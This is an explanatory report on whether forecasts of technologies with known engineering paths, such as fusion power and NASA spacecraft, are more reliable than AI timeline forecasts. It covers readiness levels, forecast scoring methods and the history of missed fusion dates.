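# Are forecasts of technologies with a known engineering path more reliable than forecasts of AI capabilities?

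## What does it mean for a technology's engineering path to be known?

Technology forecasting means predicting when a machine will exist, what it will do or what it will cost. Some of the most consequential forecasts now concern artificial intelligence (AI). An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches humans across cognitive tasks. Governments consider these forecasts when deciding how soon to regulate, and investors consider them when deciding how many data centers to pay for. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argued that knowing how reliable AI predictions are would have large social and economic consequences, even if the supposed dangers of AI turned out to be exaggerated.

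Most AGI forecasts name a year that has not come yet, so sceptics and defenders both argue from the record of other technologies. Sceptics often cite fusion power, which forecasters have for several decades predicted to be a few decades away. Defenders cite computer chips, which improved at a fairly steady rate for about half a century. Much of this argument assumes that a forecast deserves trust when engineers already know how to build the technology, and little trust when they are still waiting for an idea. Fusion fits that assumption poorly, and testing the assumption requires first defining "know how to build".

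### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, divided technical progress into grind, which comes from hard work and money, and insight, which comes from new and unexpected ideas. Their later paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh defined grind more strictly, as applying effort and resources with confidence that these will be enough. A footnote in that paper added that the difference between grind and insight is one of degree.

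They thought grind was easier to predict than insight for several reasons. Managers estimate the length of projects fairly well, provided they are not working on the project themselves. Feedback from earlier work also helps, and even video games, which require much creative labor, usually come out late but not absurdly late. When many engineers work on many parts of a problem at once, their separate setbacks and successes average out. Their prime example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. None of these reasons applies to insight. Their example there was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem then unsolved, and they thought AI might be even harder to predict, since nobody could say which ideas were missing.

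This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Armstrong and Sotala cited one psychology study and some illustrations, but did not collect grind forecasts and count how many came true. The proviso about managers also matters a great deal, because the people who publish dates for fusion plants and rockets are very often the people building them. The same paper lists conditions, drawn from research on expertise, under which experts judge well, including that the task repeats, feedback arrives, and the problem breaks into parts. A chip factory meets these conditions easily, but building the first fusion power plant is not a repeated task, and its designers may wait decades for feedback. If repetition and feedback are what make grind predictable, a technology can have a well-understood principle and still be hard to forecast.

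Armstrong and Sotala wrote that a grind forecast counts only if its author makes a good case that the goal needs no new insight. They complained that AI forecasters often skipped this step. Forecasters commonly estimated when computers would match the brain on some measure, such as operations per second, and predicted that AI would arrive then. The growth in computing was grind, but forecasters usually gave no support for the separate claim that enough computing would produce intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala thought the case for whole brain emulation, a proposal to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, was one of the few that met their requirement.

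The claim that a technology needs no new idea is itself a forecast, because engineers sometimes discover only when a design fails that they lacked an idea. The best evidence that nothing is missing is a machine that already works, and the next best is one that partly works.

In this report, a known-path technology is one whose working principle and main components people already understand when they make the forecast, so the remaining work is mostly engineering. A breakthrough-dependent technology needs at least one idea that nobody has had yet. A technology's label can change over time. The airplane was breakthrough-dependent in 1850 and known-path in 1920.

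### A ladder of knowledge

Sorting technologies into four stages is more useful than calling their engineering paths known or unknown. At the first stage, scientists know the principle and can explain why the technology should work. At the second, someone has demonstrated the effect, however briefly or expensively. At the third, a complete prototype works. At the fourth, a manufacturer makes the product and customers rely on it.

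Engineers use a finer scale called technology readiness levels (TRLs), which NASA, the US space agency, first developed in 1974. The US Department of Defense, the European Space Agency and many others later adopted it. The levels run from 1 to 9. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* pairs each level with an exit criterion, the evidence a team must have, such as a peer-reviewed publication at level 1 and documented results from a real mission at level 9. The grouping of levels into rungs below is approximate.

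| TRL | What people have done | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | Principle known |
| 2 | Formulated a use for them, still speculative | Principle known |
| 3 | Confirmed the critical function by analysis and experiment | Effect demonstrated |
| 4 | Made rough components work together in a laboratory | Effect demonstrated |
| 5 | Made components work in a relevant environment, one that imitates real use | Effect demonstrated |
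| 6 | Shown a realistic prototype in a relevant environment | Prototype working |
| 7 | Shown a prototype in the real operating environment | Prototype working |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it by test | Product manufactured |
| 9 | Used the actual system successfully | Product manufactured |

The top of the technology readiness scale fits spacecraft better than consumer goods. A space probe can reach level 9 with one successful mission, but a consumer chip also has to be manufactured in volume. The International Atomic Energy Agency allowed for this when it adapted the levels to fusion in 2024. Its *Considerations of Technology Readiness Levels for Fusion Technology Components* has a separate manufacturing scale, on which level 8 means a pilot production line and level 9 means production at full capacity over an extended period.

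By these definitions, the next generation of chips starts at a high level. Its predecessor is in mass production, the transistor works on the same principle, and the doubtful parts are particular materials and process steps that have to move from laboratory to pilot line to factory. A new rocket starts a little lower. Similar engines and tanks may have flown many times, but the vehicle as a whole is at about level 6 until it flies, and the IAEA warns that a technology mature in one application may not be ready for another. AGI as people saw it in 2012 was at level 1 at best. Armstrong and Sotala, who meant by it a machine with human-comparable cognitive performance, described something "that no-one knows how to build or whether it actually can be built". The human brain showed that general intelligence was physically possible, but it did not give engineers a principle to work from.

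A readiness level describes a technology's current maturity, and people misuse it when they treat it as a forecast of when the technology will be finished. The IAEA says that the time and money needed to climb one level vary greatly, that an immature technology can overtake a mature one, and that some technologies reach a high level but are never completed. Still, the levels give some indication of delay. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) reports that the average delay across 28 NASA programs was smaller where the technology was more mature at the start. The paper also quotes the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, as saying that there is no way to estimate how long a satellite system will take while its critical technologies are still at an early stage of discovery.

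### Fusion sits on several rungs at once

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Physicists have understood the reaction for generations and have produced it in many laboratories, but a power plant needs much more than the reaction. It has to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, and keep it stable for long periods. It also has to carry off the heat, make its own fuel and withstand the neutrons that the reaction releases. Fusion therefore looks like a known-path technology only when judged by its physical principle.

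Several of these pieces are far from ready. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) lists open gaps in materials, fuel breeding and plasma performance. One gap concerns the divertor, the component that takes most of the exhaust heat and particles from the plasma. In a compact plant, its surfaces must withstand a steady 10 to 20 megawatts per square meter, with far higher spikes, and nobody has validated a design that could do this for a pilot plant. An earlier edition, *Fusion Science & Technology Roadmap* (2025), also included a sustained burning plasma, which is kept hot by its own reactions, and control reliable enough to prevent sudden losses of confinement among the things still to be demonstrated. The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) gives a "very low" readiness level to the armor facing the plasma and to the blanket,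 a surrounding layer that breeds fuel and captures heat, though the same passage expresses hope that recent advances in materials and magnets could raise it.

Progress on one part of a technology may do little for another. In *The fixed boundary plasma equilibrium basis for a one Gigawatt electric stellarator* (2026), a team designed the plasma for a stellarator, a machine that confines plasma in a twisted magnetic field. Their plant would release 2,400 megawatts as neutrons. They assume that a wall wears out too fast above about 1 megawatt per square meter, so the plant needs about 2,400 square meters of wall. They conclude that materials limit how small the machine can be at a given power output, and that better plasma physics does not shrink it.

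How should a forecaster grade such a mixture? Dubos and colleagues faced the same problem with spacecraft. They started from a weighted average that Lee and Thomas, two researchers who had used the same NASA data to study cost growth, had already calculated for each program. Lee and Thomas multiplied each component's level by its share of the program's cost and added up the results:

system TRL = Σ (component cost ÷ program cost) × component TRL

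Dubos and colleagues then rounded this figure down, reasoning that the least mature expensive parts cause the delays. A plant with half its cost at level 8 and half at level 4 would score 6, although neither half is at that level. For fusion, the lowest grade is probably the better guide, because a plant cannot run at all without a working divertor. The Department of Energy still wants researchers to explore alternative materials for the wall, so part of the remaining work may require discovery as well as effort.

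### Dates, trends and conditions

Forecasts of these technologies also differ in whether they predict a date or a trend. A date forecast names an event and a year, such as a fusion plant supplying the grid by 2035. A trend forecast takes a measured quantity, such as transistors per chip or cost per unit, and projects that it will keep changing at its past rate. Armstrong and Sotala classed Moore's law as a non-causal model, because one can extend the curve without knowing what drives it. They proposed testing such curves by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the curve would still have held. Moore's law did well on this test, because it seemed to depend on little beyond a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe.

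A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. For example, the Department of Energy's 2025 roadmap supports a scale-up of private fusion in the 2030s, but its disclaimer makes the milestones and timelines contingent on future partnerships with industry, and the funding is up to Congress. If the money never comes, the forecast no longer applies, which is different from being wrong. That is fair, but a careless forecaster can use "with adequate funding" to excuse almost any delay unless the forecast states how much funding is needed.

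A projection of computing power to 2040 is a trend forecast, but it easily turns into a date forecast when somebody adds that AGI will arrive once computing power passes a certain level. Even if the projection is reliable, the date may not be. As Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, the reader still has to trust the expert's judgement that the level is the right one.

### How to score a forecast

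Suppose that in 2010 an engineer predicts that a new type of power plant will first supply electricity in 2030, and gives it an 80% chance of doing so by the end of 2035. The plant starts up in 2037.

The simplest score is the signed error, which is the actual year minus the forecast year. Here it is 2037 − 2030 = +7 years, and the plus sign means the event came late. The sign shows bias, so if nearly all of a field's errors are positive, its forecasts are optimistic as well as inaccurate. But the average of signed errors can mislead, because a forecast ten years too early and another ten years too late average to zero.

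A seven-year error is large for a two-year project but respectable for a fifty-year projection. A success window therefore allows an error in proportion to the horizon, the time between making the forecast and the predicted date. With a 30% window, the engineer's 20-year horizon allows an error of 6 years either way, from 2024 to 2036, and her forecast misses that range by a year. Windows are more lenient for people who forecast far ahead. If she had predicted the same date in 2000, her horizon would have been 30 years, the window would have allowed an error of 9 years, and her forecast would have counted as a success.

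Project analysts use a close relative, schedule slippage, which Dubos and colleagues define as

slippage = (actual duration − estimated duration) ÷ estimated duration × 100%

If the project began when the engineer made her forecast, its slippage is (27 − 20) ÷ 20, or 35%.

Unlike those two scores, calibration takes her 80% into account. It measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A single forecast can't show whether she is well calibrated, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. If she has made 20 forecasts at 80%, about 16 should come true, and if only 10 do, she is overconfident. The Brier score can be calculated for a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Her event didn't happen, so her score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A perfect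 score is 0, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

All of these scores are hard to apply before the event happens. In 2033 an examiner would have known only that the engineer's error was at least three years. If the examiner leaves such cases out until the plant opens, the worst forecasts stay out of the record longest, and the field's forecasts look more accurate than they are. This bias matters a good deal for fusion and AGI.

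A more precise forecast is not necessarily more reliable. A schedule may give the date of first power as March 2031 rather than "in the 2030s", but planners get that date by adding up the time for each task on the plan. The total leaves out any problem that nobody has noticed, which may take ten years to solve, so even an exact date can be wrong.

Vague forecasts have the opposite fault. "Fusion by 2035" could refer to any of three milestones that the Department of Energy charts separately for private companies: an early demonstration, a machine that reaches scientific breakeven (as much fusion energy out as heating energy in), or a power plant. A forecaster who doesn't specify one can claim success when the first of them is reached. Armstrong and Sotala met the same problem when they reduced 95 AI timelines to a single year each. Some predictors had written phrases such as "within thirty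 years", which the person scoring the forecast has to read either as a range, with a midpoint estimate of 15 years, or as a deadline of 30 years.

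## How accurate have forecasts of fusion power been?

No fusion plant has supplied electricity to a grid, so every forecast that one would do so before 2026 has failed. Judging how badly and why these forecasts failed is difficult because many forecasters attached conditions to their dates, and people who quote them often confuse one milestone with another.

To get energy from fusion, a machine has to heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to about 100 million degrees and hold them together long enough to react. Magnetic machines, such as the doughnut-shaped tokamak, hold a thin plasma for seconds or longer. Inertial machines fire lasers at a fuel pellet so it fuses before it flies apart. Physicists measure the result by Q, the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy put into the fuel. Scientific gain means a Q above 1. A demonstration plant has to generate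 enough electricity to run all its own equipment and still supply the grid, and a commercial plant has to do so reliably at a price customers will pay.

These milestones are far apart. In late 2023 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, set a record by producing 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds. It took 35 megawatts of heating, so Q was about 0.33. John Holdren, a physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, calculates in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024) that this would have made about 7 megawatts of electricity, while the machine drew about 500. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, has passed a Q of 1, but Holdren estimates that its best shot would have produced about an eightieth of the electricity it used. Holdren writes that nobody has reached true breakeven,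 while Tammy Ma, of the laboratory that runs NIF, counts ten ignitions in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*. Both are right because they are referring to different milestones.

### Seventy years of dates

The first famous date for fusion power came from Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, quotes Bhabha as predicting that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. TIME's *Science* (1955) reported this as useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought the forecast conservative. If Bhabha meant electricity, the forecast is at least 51 years late. If a controlled release of energy was enough, it was about 20 years late, because two tokamaks produced more than ten megawatts of fusion power in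 the mid-1990s.

Others in Geneva were more careful. John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's Harwell laboratory, thought nobody could forecast how or when fusion power would come, according to *Harnessing H-Power* (1955) in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper. His colleague John Dunworth thought the big obstacle was combining fusion's high temperatures with ordinary materials, which the Department of Energy still lists as a gap.

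The same TIME report carried forecasts for fission, which already powered a small plant outside Moscow. One was that a reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, would start supplying Pittsburgh in 1957, and it did so that December. Britain's plan to get 40% of its electricity from reactors by 1975 fell well short. Once a working reactor existed, it was fairly easy to predict when the next one would start running, but not how many would be built.

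By 1971 fusion researchers had better plasmas and more confidence. In *Fusion*, Post (1971), who worked on fusion at a California laboratory, expected the first applications in the 1980s and thought the economic side would be well under way by 1990. This forecast depended on budgets growing and on the next five years of research on confining plasma going well.

The most detailed forecast of the period is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy. ERDA's planners described five levels of effort, which they called Logics, and estimated when each would produce a demonstration reactor.

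| Logic | Effort | Demonstration reactor | Cost from fiscal 1978 to first operation, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Steady research | Perhaps never | No total |
| II | Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

ERDA's plan made the date depend on results as well as funding, though people who cite it usually mention only the funding. Under Logic III, a tokamak reactor would start in 1995 on optimistic assumptions about physics and engineering and in 2005 on pessimistic ones. If the results were poor enough, the planners would stop and reassess, and they gave no date for that case.

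In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant by about the end of the century, but the government never carried it out (Dean 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). An advisory panel in 1990 moved the date to 2025. According to the American Institute of Physics, a presidential panel in 1995 found that date reasonable, along with commercial plants by about 2040, if the necessary money was available. After Congress cut the budget for 1996, the American program dropped its target date altogether. Holdren, who chaired the 1995 panel, now bets against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

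NIF is a cleaner test because the event has happened. In 2004, while the laser was still under construction, Dean gave its target date for igniting a pellet as "some time around 2010". NIF announced scientific gain in December 2022, 12 years late on a six-year horizon, which is a slippage of 200%. A 30% window would have allowed an error of less than two years.

| Forecast | Event | Main condition | Error by December 2026 |
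|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955 | Electricity by 1975, in TIME's version | None | At least +51 years |
| Post, 1971 | First applications in the 1980s | Rising budgets, good physics results | At least +37 years |
| ERDA Logic III, 1976 | Demonstration reactor in 1998 | $15.5 billion, adequate progress | At least +28 years |
| US law, 1980 | Demonstration plant around 2000 | $20 billion | At least +26 years |
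| Advisory panel, 1990 | Demonstration plant in 2025 | Rising budgets, a new test machine | At least +1 year |
| NIF's target, as of 2004 | Ignition around 2010 | Completion of the laser | +12 years |

The 1990 panel does best mainly because it looked furthest ahead. A 30% window on its 35-year horizon is more than ten years, so a demonstration plant that opened in early 2035 would still count as a success.

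### ITER and the companies in late 2026

ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France, has been delayed repeatedly. Its design grew out of the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000) describes how the partners planned to decide on construction in 1998 but postponed the decision. In 2006 they signed an agreement to build it, and they expected the first plasma in 2016. Later schedules put the first plasma in 2019 and then in 2025, with full operation in 2035. In 2024 ITER's managers replaced those dates with 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for deuterium-tritium operation. If they keep to the new plan, ITER will start 18 years later than expected in 2006. That slightly overstates the delay, since they intend to start with a more complete machine than the one planned for 2025.

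ITER's assembly has gone well lately. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that ITER had installed seven of the nine large modules that make up the machine's core by the end of November 2026, and that the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027. The sixth went in almost six months ahead of the current schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). But ITER has appeared to be on schedule before. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), an anonymous plasma physicist wrote that the project had largely kept to its schedule since its 2014 restructuring, and gave it a 50% chance of a Q above 5 by 2035. Two years later, ITER's managers moved the decisive experiments to 2039.

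Private companies have promised to move faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), founded in 2018 by researchers from MIT, wanted to get fusion within ten years, and in 2022 it planned to finish building its SPARC tokamak in 2025. SPARC had still not passed a Q of 1 in August 2026, when Shankland (2026) argued on the company's blog, in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that it would be the next machine to do so. The ten-year goal runs to 2028, so CFS may yet meet it. Helion, which compresses plasma in short pulses, claimed that its Polaris machine would get fusion by 2024. Shankland counts only one machine in the world with net fusion energy, and Ma told Gizmodo in May 2026 that no other facility had come close to NIF's gain. Both work for rivals of Helion, but if they are right, Helion missed its date too. The target dates of Tokamak Energy (2030), Type One Energy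 (2031) and Renaissance Fusion (2032) have not yet passed.

The physicist writing in Astral Codex Ten did better than the fusion companies by giving probabilities. He or she put the chance of a Q above 5 by 2025 at 30% for SPARC and 5% for Helion. Neither happened, so the Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.0025. Treating the companies' dates as certain would have scored 1 both times. Two forecasts are weak evidence of calibration. The physicist's main forecast, an 80% chance that some group will pass a Q of 5 in a steady or rapidly repeating machine by 2035, is a much harder test.

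Forecasts are also overstated when people repeat them, as Bhabha's was. In December 2026 the European Commission published a fusion strategy with a 2034 deadline. Feore (2026) explains in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that this is the deadline for having rules, finance and industrial support in place, not for generating electricity. The Brussels Times nevertheless reported in the headline of *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026) that the EU had pledged power plants by 2034. In 2035, anyone who collects fusion forecasts from headlines will probably record this as a failure, even though the Commission set no target for generating electricity by 2034.

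### Is fusion always 30 years away?

An old joke says fusion is always the same number of years away, and a similar claim says AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke about fusion in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They gathered 45 publications from 1985 to 2022, noted how many years away each one put fusion, and fitted lines and curves to the numbers. By their account, fusion was 19.3 years away three decades before the paper, 28.3 two decades before, 27.8 one decade before, and 17.8 at the time of writing. They concluded that the joke is technically wrong.

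Adding each wait to the year of its forecast gives an expected date of about 2011 in 1992, about 2030 in 2002, and about 2040 in both 2012 and 2022. On these figures, the expected date moved later by about 19 years between 1992 and 2002 but did not change between 2012 and 2022. That would be an important change if the figures were reliable.

The four waits are not very solid. They match points on the curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to statements about demonstration plants, and only one of those statements dates from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". The figure of 19.3 therefore has almost no data behind it. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke. Takeda and colleagues entered both a 1996 mention of the "always 50 years away" syndrome and a 2011 book meant to dispel the idea as forecasts of 50 years. They reasoned that anyone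 who repeats the number probably shares the sentiment, which is hard to believe of someone writing to dispel it.

The straight-line fits are weaker still. In the paper's regression table, the wait shrinks by 0.25 years per calendar year for demonstration plants and by 0.43 for commercial ones, though one sentence of the text swaps the two figures. Neither slope differs significantly from zero (p = 0.21 and 0.17). Even if the slopes were exact, they would be poor evidence that fusion is on schedule, because the wait for an event that is on schedule shrinks by a full year every year. At a slope of 0.25, the expected date gets nine months later each year. The curved fits are statistically significant, but the authors attribute much of the recent optimism to private companies, whose target dates mostly haven't arrived yet. Takeda also co-founded a fusion company.

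The study's main limitation is that it measures what people expected and does not compare any forecast with an outcome. We therefore cannot use it to judge whether the hopeful researchers of 2022 knew more than those of 1989.

*Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) gives a gloomier account, based on 60 years in plasma physics. In Turchi's experience, the promised wait for a reactor has always equalled the time already spent on research, so it has grown from a decade at first to perhaps more than 50 years now. This is one man's memory, and it fits badly with the dates forecast in recent publications. But Turchi adds that people used to joke in the same way about the wait for electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Engineers could test those thrusters often and quickly, and Turchi worries that fusion machines may be too large and expensive for that.

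### Was it the money?

Fusion researchers usually explain the missed dates by saying that the forecasts assumed funding that never came. In Gizmodo, Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion startup, blames inadequate funding. The Astral Codex Ten review puts actual American spending below a funding level that, in the 1976 plan, might never have produced a fusion plant.

The budget figures support much of the review's claim. Rowberg lists what Congress appropriated for magnetic fusion each year. Converted to 1978 dollars, the total for fiscal 1978 to 1998 is about $4.5 billion, or 29% of the $15.5 billion in Logic III. The gap was widest at the planned height of reactor construction. For 1995, ERDA had planned to spend $1,041 million, and Congress provided about $168 million in the same dollars. But the claim is too strong for the early years. In fiscal 1978 and 1979, Congress provided slightly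 more than was required by Logic II, which led to a reactor in about 2005. Spending fell behind that path in 1980 and dropped steeply after 1984.

The funding condition behind the 1998 date was not met, so it would be unfair to hold the full 28-year error against the planners. The money might still not have produced a reactor. Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, thinks magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built the compact tokamak that the 1990 panel assumed, but nobody can check that.

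The plan's cost estimates look far too low. ERDA allowed $800 million in 1978 dollars, about $2 billion in 2000 dollars, to build an experimental reactor that would make net electricity. ITER will not make any, and the Astral Codex Ten review puts its cost at $45 billion. Europe's share alone has risen to €25.8 billion, according to the auditors whom Feore cites. Later inflation and the overheads of an international project explain some of the twentyfold difference, but probably not most of it. Such optimism is common among people who plan large projects, and it weakens the funding defence, because the planners promised a reactor for about $15 billion. Even if Congress had paid in full, the program might well have run out of money before it built a plant.

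American budgets also cannot explain why no other country built a fusion power plant. The United States made up about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and by 2000 the programs in Europe and Japan were considerably larger than the American one.

Projects that received their funding are a fairer test, and NIF is the best of them. Defense programs paid several billion dollars for it, and the laser began operating in 2009, but ignition took another 13 years. The original calculation held that a pellet would ignite at a certain input energy if it stayed spherical while it collapsed, but keeping it spherical involved a great deal of unsolved physics. Arianna Gleason, a fusion scientist at the SLAC laboratory in California, told Gizmodo in 2026 that researchers still do not fully understand the symmetry and instabilities of these implosions. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further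 USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that CFS raised $1.8 billion in 2021 and another $1 billion in 2026. Its SPARC project is also late, though so far by much less than NIF was.

Magnetic fusion had run into physical problems much earlier. In theory, hot plasma should drift only very slowly across a strong magnetic field, but in the first simple machines it reached the wall within microseconds. Around 1961 experimenters fixed this by reshaping the field, but turbulence still let the plasma escape within milliseconds. For years their results suggested that confinement would get worse as the plasma got hotter, which would have nearly ruled out magnetic fusion as a power source. Post describes how new field shapes and then the Soviet T-3 tokamak broke that pattern.

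Physicists could not have scheduled these discoveries in 1955, whatever their budget, because they did not yet know they needed them. Fusion depended on breakthroughs, although Bhabha thought the principle was known and only the engineering remained. In 1971, Post believed that researchers understood the causes of the earlier failures well and had effective cures. Half a century later, the Astral Codex Ten review named disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly becomes unstable and hits the wall, as the biggest risk to ITER.

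### The curve that did not slip

While the dates were slipping, the plasmas were getting enormously better. Physicists track them with the triple product:

triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time

For a given fuel, Q (the ratio of fusion power to heating power) depends on the triple product of the plasma's density, temperature and confinement time, which is how long it keeps its heat. The triple product is therefore a fair measure of progress toward scientific gain. The Astral Codex Ten review reports that it doubled every 1.8 years from 1970 to 2000, slightly faster than Moore's law, which amounts to a factor of about 100,000 over the thirty years. A forecaster who extended this trend in 1980 would have predicted the plasmas of 1990 well, while almost every predicted date for a power plant was proving wrong.

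If the earlier trend had continued, researchers would have had plasma good enough for a commercial reactor by about 2005, but the review finds little progress after 2000. According to the review, medium-sized tokamaks had gone about as far as they could. A larger plasma would hold its heat for longer, but no country was willing to pay for a large tokamak alone. Q also stalled. The largest tokamaks had reached a Q of about 0.6 by the time Rowberg wrote in 2000, and JET set its 2023 record for total energy at about half that.

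While the trend lasted, fusion performance was much easier to forecast than the arrival of a power plant. Many laboratories produced new results every few years, and one disappointing machine did not delay the others. But the trend depended on continued funding for larger machines. A forecaster who extended it in 1999 would have had three decades of excellent data and still been badly wrong about the next two decades.

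Even if the trend had continued unbroken, only the plasma problem would have been solved. The reactor wall, the fuel supply and the price of the electricity would still have been open questions. In the Belfer Center notes, Holdren judges that the problems after breakeven are not much easier than reaching breakeven.

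## How late do new rockets and spacecraft arrive?

Rockets are a better test than fusion of whether a known engineering path makes forecasts reliable. Engineers have been putting satellites into orbit since 1957, so a company that announces a new launcher is promising a version of something that already works. Many new launchers do fly, but nearly always years late. How late a space project runs depends partly on how mature its technology was when managers wrote the schedule.

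### Maturity and delay in 28 NASA programs

The link between maturity and delay is strong in the 28 NASA programs that Dubos and colleagues studied. Most were uncrewed, and they included Earth science missions and planetary probes (Dubos, 2011, *Stochastic Modeling of Responsiveness, Schedule Risk and Obsolescence of Space Systems*).

| Readiness level at start | Mean slippage | Mean on the fitted curve | Worst case on the fitted curve |
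|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

The curve for the mean is

mean slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

where a result of 1 means that the program took twice as long as planned. Each step up the scale multiplies the expected slippage by e^(−0.56), or about 0.57. Suppose managers estimate that a spacecraft will take five years. If its technology starts at level 4, the curve predicts 88% slippage and a total of 9.4 years. At level 8 it predicts 9%, or about five and a half years.

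The spread in delays also narrows as technology matures. At every level, at least one program finished almost exactly on time. This surprised the researchers at levels 4 and 5, and they guessed that those managers had put generous margins into their estimates. The worst cases differed much more between levels. On a curve fitted to them, a five-year plan could take more than 15 years at level 4 but only about six at level 8. The spread matters more to a forecaster than the average does, because if every level-4 program took exactly 78% longer than planned, planners could correct their estimates by adding 78%.

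From these results, Dubos and colleagues calculated that a level 6 program that adds 30% to its estimate still has a 50% chance of finishing late. Adding 43% cuts the risk to 20%, and adding 56% cuts it to 5%. These margins are probably too small. The researchers assumed that slippage follows a bell curve, which the sample was too small to check, and estimated the standard deviation as a quarter of the range. That rule suits a sample of about 30, but the study had about six programs per level, and six draws from a bell curve typically span only about 2.5 standard deviations. Dividing the range by 2.5 instead raises the margin for a 5% risk at level 6 from 56% to about 72%.

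### Conrow's criticism

The curve for the mean had a reported R² of 0.94, meaning that it accounted for 94% of the variation among the five averages it was fitted to, one per level. But averaging removes the scatter among individual programs, which matters to a manager who has only one program.

In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011), Edmund Conrow, a specialist in project risk, used the same 28 programs to re-examine the claims of Dubos and colleagues about readiness and schedule risk. El-Khoury and Kenley summarize several of his recalculations in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (2014). He regressed schedule change on readiness, using NASA data that Lee and Thomas had published, and got an R² of only 0.26. When he repeated the calculations of Dubos and colleagues and adjusted for the small number of data points,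 he got 0.52 and 0.02.

Conrow also objected to averaging readiness levels. The numbers only put stages in order, so the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 7 to 8. In *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients* (2011), he used judgements of relative maturity to put the levels on a true numerical scale. El-Khoury and Kenley give his fitted formula as 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³, which makes level 8 almost six times as mature as level 4, rather than twice. They doubt that experts can say what "six times as mature" means, but they agree that analysts should not average the raw levels.

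Dubos and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. In his dissertation, finished six months before Conrow's note on schedules, Dubos repeats the original analysis but concedes that readiness scores are partly subjective.

Conrow's figures don't reverse the direction of the effect, but they make it a much weaker guide to any one program. He also co-authored a later study that supports the link between immature technology and delay. Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, found that American weapon systems with more mature technology had less schedule growth, but no less cost growth. Systems with more mature designs, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, had less of both.

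El-Khoury and Kenley tested the idea on the histories of 19 aeronautical technologies that NASA had worked on. For the 12 that reached level 9, the standard deviation of the remaining development time was more than ten years up to level 5 and 5.6 years at level 6. They took this as support for the official advice to mature a technology before building a product around it. But most of that drop comes from one aircraft technology, the tiltrotor, which took 22 years to go from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation is 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6.

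Forecasters can infer little about the pace of later work from the pace of early work. Technologies that moved quickly from level 2 to level 3 also tended to move quickly from 3 to 4, with a correlation of 0.9. But the time spent on the steps above level 6 was almost unrelated to the time spent on the early ones. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest this is because, around level 6, researchers often pass a technology to the people who have to build a working system.

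### NASA's record in 2026

Every year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits NASA's major projects, those costing more than $250 million. The latest audit, GAO's *NASA* (2026), covers 18 projects in development. Only two slipped during the year, by a month each, and three reported cost overruns, totaling $501 million. Measured against their official baselines, the 18 projects were a combined 14 years late, an average of about nine months each, and $4.7 billion over budget. The Orion crew capsule accounted for almost three quarters of that $4.7 billion.

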